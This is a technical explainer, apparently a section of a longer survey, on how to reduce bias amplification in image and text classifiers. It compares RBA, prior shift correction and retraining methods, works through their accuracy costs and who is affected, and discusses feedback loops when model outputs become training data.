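The 0.001 is an average of signed values, so opposite errors can cancel, which is an important weakness of the result. For example, men's share of the model's oven predictions was 10 points too low before the change, and a higher threshold can only change predictions from man to woman. If the object predictions stayed the same, the error for ovens was therefore at least as large afterwards. RBA's constraints would instead require a higher share of men among the oven predictions.

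Wang and Russakovsky do not report how many of the 66 objects ended up within 0.05 of their training rates. The threshold clearly did better than RBA on the measure used for the 2017 paper's main result, but it is not known whether it also did better for individual objects.

One threshold would probably achieve less on imSitu, where the skews are more evenly divided between the genders. Men are the majority for 137 of the 212 verbs (64.6%). Lowering the men's share by one point for every verb would reduce mean amplification by only about 0.3 points ((137 − 75) / 212), compared with 0.7 points on MS-COCO. Removing all 4.2 points of the test set's amplification would take a shift of about 14 points, which would put many verbs that now satisfy their constraints far outside the margin.

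### Prior shift correction

Another simple method, prior shift correction, adjusts a model's probabilities when labels are more or less common in new data than they were in training. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula, which they describe as already well known:

P_new(y | x) = P_train(y | x) × [P_new(y) / P_train(y)] / Z

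Here P_train(y | x) is the probability the model gives label y for input x. P_train(y) and P_new(y) are the label's frequencies, or priors, in the training data and the new data. Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerators over all labels, makes the probabilities total 1.

The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, by which P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). Here P(x | y) describes what examples of a label look like, and P(y) is how common the label is. If only P(y) has changed, dividing P(y | x) by the old P(y) and multiplying by the new one gives the right probability.

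Saerens and colleagues give the example of a case-control study, in which medical researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Suppose a model trained on such data gives a patient an 80% probability of having the disease, but only 10% of the general population has it. The correction multiplies each predicted probability by that class's share of the population and divides by its share of the training data. This gives 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.16 for "disease" and 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.36 for "no disease". Dividing 0.16 by the sum of the two, 0.52, gives a corrected probability of disease of 31%.

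In one experiment, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes and tested it on data in which the first class made up between 10% and 90% of the examples. When the first class made up 10%, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When the classes were equally common, as in training, the correction had no effect.

The second result shows why the formula cannot do what RBA was designed to do. If the target is the training rate, P_new(y) equals P_train(y), so every ratio is 1 and the probabilities don't change. Prior shift correction adjusts for a difference between two datasets, whereas bias amplification is a difference between the training data and the model's own predictions. The formula is an alternative to RBA only when the target differs from the training rate.

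Saerens and colleagues also developed a version for when the new frequencies are unknown. It starts with the training frequencies, corrects the probabilities, and averages them over the new data to get a better estimate of the frequencies. It then repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate stops changing. In the experiment with the artificial classes, it estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7%, which was close enough to raise accuracy to 93.6%.

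This procedure can worsen bias amplification because it treats the model's exaggeration as a real change in the data. The earlier model's probabilities of "woman" averaged 73.5% over 100 cooking images, although only 67 showed women. If women were also 67% of the cooks in training, the procedure's estimate starts at 67% and moves to 73.5% in the next step. Correcting the probabilities towards that figure raises their average to 77%, and the estimate keeps rising until it settles at about 84%. Saerens and colleagues warn that good estimates require reasonably accurate probabilities.

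### Colour and greyscale photographs

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* compares RBA with prior shift correction and several other methods on CIFAR-10S, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For five of the kinds, 95% of the training images are in colour, and for the other five, 95% are in greyscale. The test set contains every photograph in both formats, so the kind of object is not correlated with the format.

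An ordinary network trained on this mixture correctly classified 89.0% of the colour test photographs, whereas a network trained only on greyscale images correctly classified 93.0%. Because of the correlation, the first network had learned to treat colour as evidence for the five kinds of object that were usually in colour.

The researchers applied prior shift correction to a network trained to choose among 20 combinations of object and format. Each common combination made up 9.5% of the training images and each rare one 0.5%, while the target for each was 5%. The correction therefore multiplied the probabilities of common combinations by 0.53 and those of rare ones by 10, then rescaled the results. Finally, the researchers added the two probabilities for each kind of object and chose the object with the highest total.

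Suppose the training photographs of cats were mostly in colour and those of ships mostly in greyscale. The network gives a colour photograph an 80% probability of "cat, colour" and a 10% probability of "ship, colour". After multiplication, these become 0.42 and 1.0, so the prediction changes from cat to ship. The network favoured "cat" partly because colour photographs of ships were rare in training, but they are not rare in the test set.

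The results, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Method | Remaining skew | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.074 | 88.5% ± 0.3 |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 0.066 | 89.1% ± 0.4 |
| RBA | 0.054 | 88.6% ± 0.4 |
| Prior shift correction | 0.040 | 90.3% ± 0.5 |
| Prior shift correction, then RBA | not reported | 90.4% |
| Separate classifiers for each format | 0.004 | 92.0% ± 0.1 |

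The remaining skew is the share of the more common format among the predictions for each kind of object, minus 0.5, averaged over the ten kinds. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the measure always uses the larger share. The ± figures give 95% confidence intervals.

RBA and prior shift correction were applied to the same 20-way network, which was 87.3% accurate without either. RBA raised accuracy by 1.3 points and prior shift correction by 3.0. Adding RBA to prior shift correction made almost no difference. One likely reason for RBA's smaller gain is that it stops changing predictions once the constraints are satisfied. The researchers set a margin of 0.05, and a skew of 0.054 remained after RBA. Prior shift correction has no margin and applies its full adjustment to every image.

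The best method requires retraining. It uses one network with two output layers, one for colour and one for greyscale, and each training image updates only the output layer for its own format. Neither layer can learn a link between format and object, because each is trained on only one format. At test time, the method adds the two layers' scores. Using only the layer that matches the photograph's format gave a lower accuracy, 88.9%, because each layer had been trained on few examples of half the objects and the other layer's scores compensate for this.

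### Celebrity faces

The researchers repeated the comparison on CelebA, where the task was to recognise attributes such as smiling. On average, 80% of the people showing an attribute were of one gender. For the test, they weighted the images so that men and women counted equally for each attribute, and set RBA's target to an even split.

| Method | Mean average precision | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
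| Ordinary network | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| RBA | 73.6% | not reported |
| Separate classifiers for each gender | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6% | −0.061 |

RBA did slightly worse than no correction. The table omits prior shift correction because the network predicted each attribute independently, and the researchers did not treat its outputs as joint probabilities of attribute and gender. Unlike the CIFAR-10S figures, these figures are not averaged over several training runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

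Oversampling, which shows the network rare combinations more often during training, gave a modest improvement on CIFAR-10S but ranked first on CelebA. The researchers explain that it works best when the groups look similar, the skew is moderate and the dataset is large. When they replaced the greyscale images in CIFAR-10S with pictures from a different collection, oversampling reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6% because the network memorised the few pictures that were repeated. Separate classifiers raised accuracy to 83.5% in the same test, and on CelebA they improved 24 of 34 attributes, including every attribute with a skew above 80%.

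Both comparisons tested how well methods remove the correlation completely, so they do not show that RBA is a poor way to restore training rates. In their test data the correlation was absent or cancelled out by weighting, so a method gained accuracy by ignoring the training rates. If the test photographs had kept the 95% skew, "cat", the network's original preference in the example above, would have been right eight times as often as "ship", and prior shift correction towards an even split would have introduced an error.

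Which CelebA amplification figure is best also depends on the target. Oversampling's −0.061 is the best result in the table if the goal is an even split, but the ideal is zero if the goal is to match the training rates. The ordinary network was already the closest to zero, at 0.010, so RBA had hardly any average amplification to remove.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Three recent studies tested other methods, but none tested RBA or posterior regularization. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared methods on seven image datasets, tuning the training settings separately for each method, including the ordinary network. Most of the specialised methods then failed to beat the ordinary network reliably. For recognising wavy hair in CelebA, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 86.6% and a gap of 6.8 points between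 men and women. Resampling and separate classifiers had slightly lower accuracy (86.4%) and larger gaps (7.0 and 6.9 points).

This weakens the case for retraining, but it does not directly contradict the earlier CelebA results, which covered 34 attributes and gave men and women equal weight. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy and the gap between groups, not bias amplification. They show that the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network's weights) and the size of its steps affect fairness as well as accuracy. An apparent advantage over a poorly tuned network may therefore disappear once that network is properly tuned.

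Artificial correlations may also be a poor test of fairness methods. On Waterbirds, which links bird species to backgrounds, several methods improved both accuracy and fairness, which they seldom did on the datasets about people. CIFAR-10S has the same kind of artificial link, so its results may overstate how much the methods would help with gender. A method that does well on one artificial dataset can also do badly on another. Separate classifiers performed best on CIFAR-10S but reduced accuracy on Waterbirds from 85.6% to 74.6%.

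The effect of resampling also depends on which groups the developer balances. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained models on images and text in which an attribute was correlated with the label, then tested them on data without the correlation. Balancing the combinations of attribute and label improved performance, while balancing the attribute alone tended to make it worse than no correction. Balancing the attribute alone can leave the correlation in place. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of men and women may still have two women for every man among the cooks. To remove the correlation, the developer has to balance the genders within each activity.

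Alloula and colleagues found that even a visible accuracy gap between two groups does not by itself justify balancing them. In their data, the gap arose because one group contained more examples that followed the misleading correlation. Using that group for the correction harmed overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. Balancing the attribute that caused the problem, together with the label, narrowed the gap.

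The third study returns to imSitu with a more capable model. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) uses visual features from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, to recognise 200 activities. It measures amplification as leakage, using an attacker that guesses gender from the model's outputs. A network trained on the CLIP features chose the right activity for 44.1% of the images and had an amplification of 8.7 points. Without any training on imSitu, CLIP had an accuracy of 30.7% and an amplification of 7.1 points. Amplification therefore persists with better features, although these leakage figures are not comparable with the 0.042 that Zhao and colleagues measured.

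Tong and colleagues then tried to hide irrelevant details about people by making the model score each image on hundreds of concepts, such as "a stove" or "a kitchen", before choosing an activity. This lowered amplification only to 8.2 points, because the pattern of scores still carried information about gender. When they removed the concepts most closely linked to gender and retrained the model, the remaining ones still revealed gender.

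Adversarial training, which adjusts a model to make gender harder for a second model to predict from its outputs, worked better and reduced amplification by 28% with a very small loss of accuracy. In the 2019 comparison, the adversarial methods had lowered accuracy and increased amplification on CIFAR-10S and CelebA. Tong and colleagues changed only the final layer, not the CLIP features, which may explain why their model lost so little accuracy.

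## What does matching the training distribution cost in accuracy?

A model with calibrated probabilities makes the fewest mistakes when it outputs the most probable label for every image, so a correction that changes its labels lowers its expected accuracy. Suppose the model gives "woman" a probability p above one half. The label "woman" is right with probability p, and "man" would be right with probability 1 − p. Changing the label therefore loses

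p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

correct answers on average. The loss is 0.8 for an image at 90%, 0.2 for one at 60%, and close to zero for one just above 50%. The cheapest way to reach a given share of women is to change the least certain images first.

In the 100 cooking images from the discussion of forced choice, the probability of "woman" is 90% for 50 images, 60% for 30 and 20% for 20. The top predictions are right for 45, 18 and 16 of these images on average, or 79 in total. They label 80 images "woman", which is 13 more than the training rate of 67%. Changing 13 of the images at 60% costs 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 correct answers and leaves 76.4. Stopping at the edge of the 0.05 margin takes only 8 changes and leaves 77.4. The table compares these corrections with some less efficient ones:

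| Rule | Labelled "woman" | Right | Men recognised | Women recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction | 80 | 79.0 | 48% | 94% |
| Change the 8 least certain | 72 | 77.4 | 58% | 87% |
| Change the 13 least certain | 67 | 76.4 | 64% | 82% |
| Change all 30 at 60% | 50 | 73.0 | 85% | 67% |
| Change 13 "woman" labels at random | 67 | 71.5 | 57% | 79% |
| Draw every label at random | 67 on average | 70.2 | 55% | 78% |

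The fourth row is where RBA's loop ended in the earlier example, with 6 fewer correct answers. The fifth row shows a correction that ignores certainty and flips predictions at random. It reaches the same total as the correction that loses the fewest correct answers, but loses almost three times as many. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes a method in the EthicML library that works this way, flipping randomly chosen predictions until groups receive an outcome at equal rates.

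The last two columns show that whether the correction lowers accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Before the correction, the model mislabels 17 men and 4 women. After 13 changes, it mislabels 11.8 of each on average, because the predicted share can equal the true share only if the two kinds of error balance. Overall accuracy, which weights every image equally, falls, but the average of the two recognition rates, which gives men and women equal weight as groups, rises from 71% to 73%.

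### Drawing labels at random

For the last row of the table, each label is sampled from the predicted probabilities. An image with a 60% probability of "woman" gets that label with 60% probability, and "man" otherwise. If the probabilities are calibrated, this gives the right share of women on average. Sampling also needs no constraints or batch of test images, so it would suit a service that must label each photograph as it arrives.

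The lottery loses a lot of accuracy because it also changes labels the model is fairly sure of. If the model gives its top prediction probability p, a label drawn by lottery is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². For an image at 90%, that is 82%, whereas the top prediction would be right 90% of the time. Across the 100 images, the lottery departs from the top prediction 21 times on average, and 4 of those changes go in the wrong direction, from "man" to "woman". The correction that loses the least accuracy makes only 13 changes, all from "woman" to "man" and all among the doubtful images.

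The total is also unreliable, since the number of women varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 4. Two draws would give different labels to about 30 of the 100 images. Random sampling makes sense when an output only has to be typical of a population, but it is a poor way to label the person in a particular photograph.

### Small corrections cost very little

In the example, every change costs the same 0.2 because 30 images share one probability. Real probabilities are spread out, so the first changes are almost free and later ones cost more. Suppose that, near 50%, the probabilities are evenly spread with density d, where d = 1 means an even spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Adding up the losses shows that moving the women's share by s costs

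s² / d

in accuracy. With d = 1, moving the share by 4 points costs 0.16 points of accuracy, and moving it by 13 points costs 1.7.

A margin therefore preserves more accuracy than its size suggests, because it avoids the changes that would reduce accuracy most. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) analyses the same kind of gain, the accuracy a corrected classifier regains when a developer relaxes the required level of fairness. It argues that developers may need to adjust that level after deployment. RBA and posterior regularization both allow this without retraining, because they apply the margin only at prediction time.

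RBA changes predictions in roughly the order that loses the least accuracy. Its shift first changes the images with the smallest difference in score between "woman" and "man", which are also the least certain images when those are the only two options. With hundreds of possible labels, the order can lose more accuracy than necessary. Suppose one image's two best labels have probabilities of 50% and 40%, and another's have 5% and 3.5%. Switching to the second-best label loses an expected 0.10 correct answers on the first image but only 0.015 on the second. RBA still switches the first image sooner, because the difference in score depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and 50 to 40 is a smaller ratio than 5 to 3.5.

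### Why the published losses are so small

Zhao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues report accuracy losses of no more than 0.13 percentage points. The losses were small partly because the corrections were modest, and the loss in the formula grows with the square of the correction. But the accuracy measure also leaves out most of any loss in recognising gender.

The imSitu score covers every role, but gender affects only the agent. The earlier picture of a man carrying a baby has four roles, so a wrong gender reduces that image's score by a quarter. An image with the wrong verb scores zero whatever its gender label, and the baseline model picked the right verb only about a third of the time on the full dataset. If the correction changed no verbs, a one-point loss in gender accuracy would therefore lower the overall score by roughly a twelfth of a point (1/3 × 1/4). On these assumptions,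 a reported loss of 0.1 points is compatible with a loss of more than one point in gender accuracy.

The MS-COCO score is even less informative. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an average over the objects, which do not include "man" and "woman", so a wrong gender label does not lower the score unless the predicted objects also change.

Both papers also omit how many changed labels became right and how many became wrong. Accuracy reflects only the difference between these two numbers. In the example, the 13 changes correct an average of 5.2 mistakes and introduce an average of 7.8. Accuracy could barely move because the correction changed very few labels, or because it changed many and the gains and losses cancelled out.

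A proper test would measure gender accuracy on its own, separately for men and women, among images whose verb the model got right. It would count the labels that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and report separately the images where the correction changed the verb. It would also check on held-out images how often labels near the cut-off are right, since the loss in accuracy depends on that, and compare this loss with the smallest that any correction could achieve. Zhao and colleagues had the true labels needed for most of this, so they could have reported most of these results.

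### When the cost is unavoidable

As Leino and colleagues showed for two classes with bell-shaped features, the best possible classifier cannot give up its amplification without making more mistakes. They do not say how many more, but their assumptions make it possible to calculate. Suppose again that 75% of examples belong to the majority, and that a developer moves the cut-off until 75% of the predictions do too:

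| Distance between classes | Amplification removed | Best accuracy | Accuracy after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 points | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 2 | 4 points | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 14 points | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 24 points | 75.1% | 68.8% |

Matching the training distribution barely reduces accuracy when the features separate the classes well, but reduces it seriously when they provide little information about the class. In the last row, the matched predictions are less accurate than always predicting the majority class, which would be right 75% of the time. However, they identify about 38% of the minority class, compared with 3% for the most accurate classifier.

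### When correction is free or helps

All these loss calculations depend on the probabilities being right. If they are wrong, changing labels from "woman" to "man" lowers accuracy on those images by 2q − 1, where q is the share of them that really show women. When q is below one half, the change improves accuracy.

Suppose only 12 of the 30 images at 60% show women, so that the true share of women is 61%, the same as the training rate. The top predictions are then right for 73 images. Changing 19 of the 30 to "man" matches the training rate and raises the expected number of correct predictions to 76.8. The model's own probabilities would have implied a loss of 3.8 instead of a gain of 3.8. A developer has to check the probabilities against labelled images to find out which case applies.

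Such gains occur in practice, as the earlier experiments with deleting weak features showed. Leino and colleagues' method measures each feature's influence, meaning how strongly the model's output responds to it on average. It keeps the features with the strongest influence towards each class and sets the weights of the rest to zero. A search over how many to keep on each side finds the combination with the least amplification, among those that make no more errors on the training data than the original model. These are some of the results on test data, where "excess" is the overprediction of the majority class:

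| Dataset | Excess before | Excess after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | 7.7 points | 0.2 | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, birds and frogs | 1.8 | 0.4 | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Prostate | 47.3 | 10.0 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 | 8.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Glioma | 17.4 | 12.2 | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Colon | 23.1 | 22.6 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| PC/Mac | 1.6 | 1.4 | 89.0% | 88.0% |

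The reduction for CelebA is 95% in the paper's introduction, about 98% in its results section, and 97% when calculated from the table. Most of the models became less biased and more accurate, but PC/Mac is an exception. The search prevents extra errors only on the training data, so accuracy on new data can still fall.

The same study's comparison method, a standard penalty that pushes small weights to zero, increased both accuracy and amplification on the colon data. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.5%, and the excess rose from 23.1 to 35.5 points. The majority class makes up 64.5% of that dataset, so the penalised model must have gained accuracy by predicting that class for every example.

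These results are limited evidence about RBA, because deleting features changes which examples the model considers more likely to belong to a class. For images whose predicted verb stays the same, RBA only moves the cut-off and keeps their order from most to least likely to show a woman. If that order is poor, moving the cut-off can correct only some of the errors. Leino and colleagues did not test moving the cut-off on these datasets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on the prostate data, for instance, it could have achieved.

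### Accuracy and amplification during training

Developers also face this trade-off when they train a model. Hall and colleagues varied the weight decay, the penalty that keeps a network's weights small, between 0.00001 and 0.01. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was highest at about 0.00019, while bias amplification was lowest at about 0.00052. They conclude that designers may sometimes have to choose between higher accuracy and lower amplification.

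The two settings appear to be neighbours on a grid of eight values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the experiment shows only roughly how far apart the true optima are. The results for network size are similar, however. Accuracy kept rising with every increase in depth and width, even past the sizes at which amplification was lowest. A developer who tunes only for accuracy would go past the point of least amplification in all three cases. Hall and colleagues recommend considering amplification during tuning, which requires group labels for the images used to choose the settings.

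### The people whose labels change

Matching the training distribution loses an average of 2.6 correct answers in 100, but it changes the labels of 13 people. About eight of them are women whom the model had labelled correctly and now calls men, because it had labelled too many people as women overall. The same photograph of a woman, given a 60% probability of showing a woman, might keep its label in one batch and lose it in another, depending on who else is in the batch.

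A wrong tag on a photograph may do little harm, but the same trade-off applies to job applications. Hall and colleagues note that reducing a model's bias below the level in its data may mean giving qualified members of the advantaged group a worse outcome than similarly qualified members of the other group.

Which people a correction affects can depend heavily on the method. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) applied several fairness methods to five datasets, tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness, and compared whose predictions each method changed. On every dataset, less than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them.

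Running the same method again can also change predictions for different people. On the Adult income dataset, one method that builds fairness into training changed 19% of predictions on average, but only 0.06% of people had their predictions changed in all ten runs. A method that flips the least confident predictions changed 11%, for the same people every time. RBA resembles the second method because its shift is fixed once the model and the batch are fixed. A consistent method can still change many predictions. On another dataset, the method that flips the least confident predictions changed 48% of all predictions, while separate thresholds for each group changed 18%.

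Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that fairness corrections can make predictions depend more on chance. They trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The models' predictions mostly matched. After a correction that reduced differences in error rates between groups, predictions remained consistent for roughly half of the students, but for 20% they were little more consistent across seeds than coin flips. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the change did not show in the usual figures.

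Long and colleagues explain that a constraint can rule out the single best model and leave several equally good ones that treat individuals differently. In one example, the most accurate cut-off is unique but violates the fairness limit. Two other cut-offs, one on each side of it, satisfy the limit with equal accuracy, and people who fall between them get different results depending on which one the developer picks. A developer who matches a label rate using fixed scores has less freedom, because only one cut-off gives the right total unless there are ties. But retraining the model produces new scores, which may move people near the cut-off to the other side. Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several models, which reduces the disagreement.

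Krco and colleagues propose that developers report five things about any correction: how many people it affects, in which direction their results change, how the overall rate of favourable decisions changes, which subgroups it affects, and which it neglects. Neither founding paper on bias amplification gives this information, and readers cannot work it out from a table of label rates.

### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

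Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that measured losses of accuracy can be misleading. They study COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Because the COMPAS model is secret, they trained a common type of model on its published scores. They calculated that Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be classed as high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in their model's predictions, so the model amplified the disparity.

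Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then adjusted a model until it classed Black and other defendants as low risk at nearly equal rates. Its accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants and from 81.9% to 78.2% for others. They argue that this drop is not a real loss to society. The model is supposed to predict crime, but the data record arrests, and police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour. They cite estimates that Black people are 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. Some of the added "errors" would then involve people who were arrested again but posed no greater risk than others who were not.

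The reasoning is sound in principle. The cost formula measures agreement with the recorded label, and if that label is wrong more often for one group, a change that reduces agreement with the record can bring the prediction closer to the truth. But nobody has measured accuracy against actual reoffending, which is largely unobservable. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that the adjustment does not reduce safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data.

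Their own counts suggest that the adjustment went much further. The adjusted model equalised the rates by giving almost every defendant the same label (607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others). This label is "low risk" if "positive" means what it does in the article's conclusion, but an earlier passage defines it the other way round. Measured against records of rearrest within two years, the adjusted model made 103 fewer correct predictions than the original. Raising the low-risk rate of Black defendants from 65% to the others' 87% would also have equalised the rates, and would have lost about 57 correct predictions even if the extra people had been chosen at random. The large loss therefore resulted from both the requirement of equal rates and an inefficient way of meeting it.

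A second adjustment, which aimed at equal error rates, supports their thesis better. It reduced correct predictions, meaning those that matched the rearrest records, only from 952 to 944 out of 1,244. This small loss does not depend on any assumption about biased arrests.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument mostly does not carry over to correcting bias amplification. They want equal rates, while matching the training rate would bring the ratio of 2.66 back to 2.07 and preserve the disparity they object to. Their defence also requires recorded labels to differ systematically from what they are meant to measure. Annotators may make mistakes when they record that a photograph shows a woman cooking, but there is no known equivalent of biased policing that would make predictions newly scored as wrong actually right, so the correct answers lost on the cooking images are a real loss of accuracy.

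Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also rely on legal scholars and computer scientists who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some less discriminatory than others. The experiments on weight decay and weak features give this some support. The possibility of such alternatives is a reason to look for a better model before correcting the current one's labels, but it does not reduce the accuracy lost by changing those labels once the model is fixed and its probabilities are correct.

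## Is the training distribution the right target?

Matching the training distribution is a sensible target when every input has a correct label and the new inputs resemble the training data. It is harder to defend when a model makes decisions about people, or when its training data misrepresent the world.

### Accuracy and equal rates

If the new images resemble the training images, a perfectly accurate model meets the target automatically. It usually fails the main alternative, demographic parity, which requires predicting a label at the same rate for every group. Wang and Russakovsky give an example in which 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. A perfectly accurate model predicts painting for 75% of the women and 25% of the men. Equalising those rates would require mislabelling at least 20 of the 80 people.

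The training data also help to show which errors do more harm. Wang and Russakovsky argue that an error can be worse when it repeats a historical stereotype. For example, wrongly labelling women as cooking has a more negative connotation than wrongly labelling men as cooking. Comparing predictions with the correlations in the training data distinguishes these two errors, which a plain error count does not.

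### When predictions become training data

Matching also limits how far a bias can grow when models learn from the output of earlier models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an image tagger trained on public photographs. Some users post new photographs online with the tagger's labels, and the developer later collects them to train the next version. Any bias the tagger added is then in the training data, and the next version can add more.

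Their example is a set of photographs of women who work in healthcare, with twice as many nurses as doctors. Nothing in the pictures shows which job a woman has, so the most accurate rule is to label every new photograph "nurse". If the dataset starts with 200 nurses and 100 doctors and gains 100 photographs labelled this way in each round, the nurses' share rises from 67% to 75%, then 80%, and eventually approaches 100%. A model that labels a random two thirds of the new photographs "nurse" keeps the share at 67%, although it is right less often.

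Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the label rates of the data they learned from. Despite the name, this is a form of distribution matching. The condition is

|φ(Q) − E[φ(Q_f)]| ≤ δ

where Q is the training distribution and φ is the statistic of interest, such as the share of photographs labelled "nurse". Q_f is the same set of inputs with labels from the trained model f, and E is the average over training sets and training runs. The error δ is the largest average difference allowed. The condition must hold for every possible labelling of the same kind of inputs, because the labels in the dataset change as predictions enter it.

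In each round, the dataset gains m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, after any number of rounds,

distance from the original human rate ≤ (m + k)/m × δ

as long as δ does not increase as the dataset grows. With 5,000 new examples per round and an error of 2 points, the limits are:

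| Labelled by people (m) | Labelled by the model (k) | (m + k)/m | Limit on total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 points |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 2 | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 10 points |
| 100 | 4,900 | 50 | 100 points |

The third row shows why the drift stops. If the dataset is already 8 points away from the human rate and the model adds 2 more, the model's labels are 10 points off. A fifth of the new batch is labeled by people, whose labels match the human rate, so the batch as a whole is 8 points off. This matches the existing dataset, so adding the batch causes no further drift. Without human labels, the batch would be 10 points off and the drift would continue.

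The same arithmetic applies to RBA's margin, which lets each predicted rate differ from its target by up to 5 points, although Taori and Hashimoto did not test RBA. If a developer recalculates the targets from the latest dataset in every round, and the model supplies four fifths of the new labels, the total drift could reach 25 points. Keeping the rates from the original human labels as the targets would limit the drift to 5 points, if RBA met its constraints.

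### Experiments with images and text

Taori and Hashimoto simulated the loop on three tasks. The first used small pictures from an image generator, half of which showed dogs. The dataset began with 50,000 images and gained 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share of images that the model labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved by 1.6 and 2.4 points because the dataset was growing. They connect this stability to the conjecture in *Distributional Generalization* that classifiers which fit their training data perfectly also reproduce its label rates. When they instead trained the model each round on just 50,000 images drawn at random from the growing dataset, the drift was larger and closer to the theorem's limit.

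The second task was imSitu, with the same kind of model that Zhao and colleagues had corrected. For activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people, the average share of women was 70% in the data and 90% in the first model's predictions. After 16 rounds of feedback, the predicted share was 97% when 80% of the images were model-labelled and 95% when half were. For activities in which women made up 20% to 40% of the people, their predicted share fell below 10%, so the loop strengthened stereotypes in both directions. The theorem gave no useful limit, because with an initial error of 20 points it allowed a share of up to 170% with 80% model-labelled images and 110% with half. Most of the exaggeration came from the first model, which added 20 points before any feedback began, while the 16 rounds added at most 7 more.

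For the third task, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from a collection chosen for its varying levels of toxicity. The model wrote 80% of the new examples. Taori and Hashimoto compared two ways of producing text. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the most probable candidates, while beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, much as a classifier outputs its top prediction. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text:

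| After 13 rounds | Quotation marks per text | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 → 0.6 | 14.5%, unchanged |
| Beam search | 2.5 → 5.7 | 14.5% → 11.5% |

Beam search exceeded the theorem's limit for quotation marks, which is possible because nothing guaranteed that its error would stay at the initial level.

Taori and Hashimoto then tried to stabilise beam search by deliberately overfitting the model, on the theory that a model which has memorised its training data behaves more like a sampler. They trained it for five times as long in each round, and the final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model became far worse at predicting new text, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts each word) rose from 32 to 599. A quarter of the five-word sequences it produced came straight from the training data, compared with 11% before. The experiment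 supports the theory, but Taori and Hashimoto leave open whether such a model would be useful.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. If models supplied 24% of the new training examples in every round, the factor in the theorem would be only 1.3. But that figure covers old and new pages together, so the share among new pages is probably higher. The share also varied by source, from 11.6% on the most central websites, such as those of large institutions and platforms, to 27.5% on the least connected ones.

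Experiments with language models have given conflicting results on whether such loops strengthen a bias. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, had an 8-billion-parameter model continue news articles, then trained it on its own continuations. They reduced the proportion of left-leaning articles in each round to imitate users leaving a service that suits them badly. After three rounds, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning had risen from 55.9% to 71.4%. When the model was trained on human-written articles in the same changing proportions, the share reached 59.8%. Restarting from the original model in each round weakened the effect, giving 64.9% with generated text and 60.9% with human text. In tests on related models, keeping the earlier data slowed the rise in political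 bias but did not stop it. Because the first training set was 60% left-leaning, the model was not exaggerating that set's majority, so this is not bias amplification as the 2017 measure defines it.

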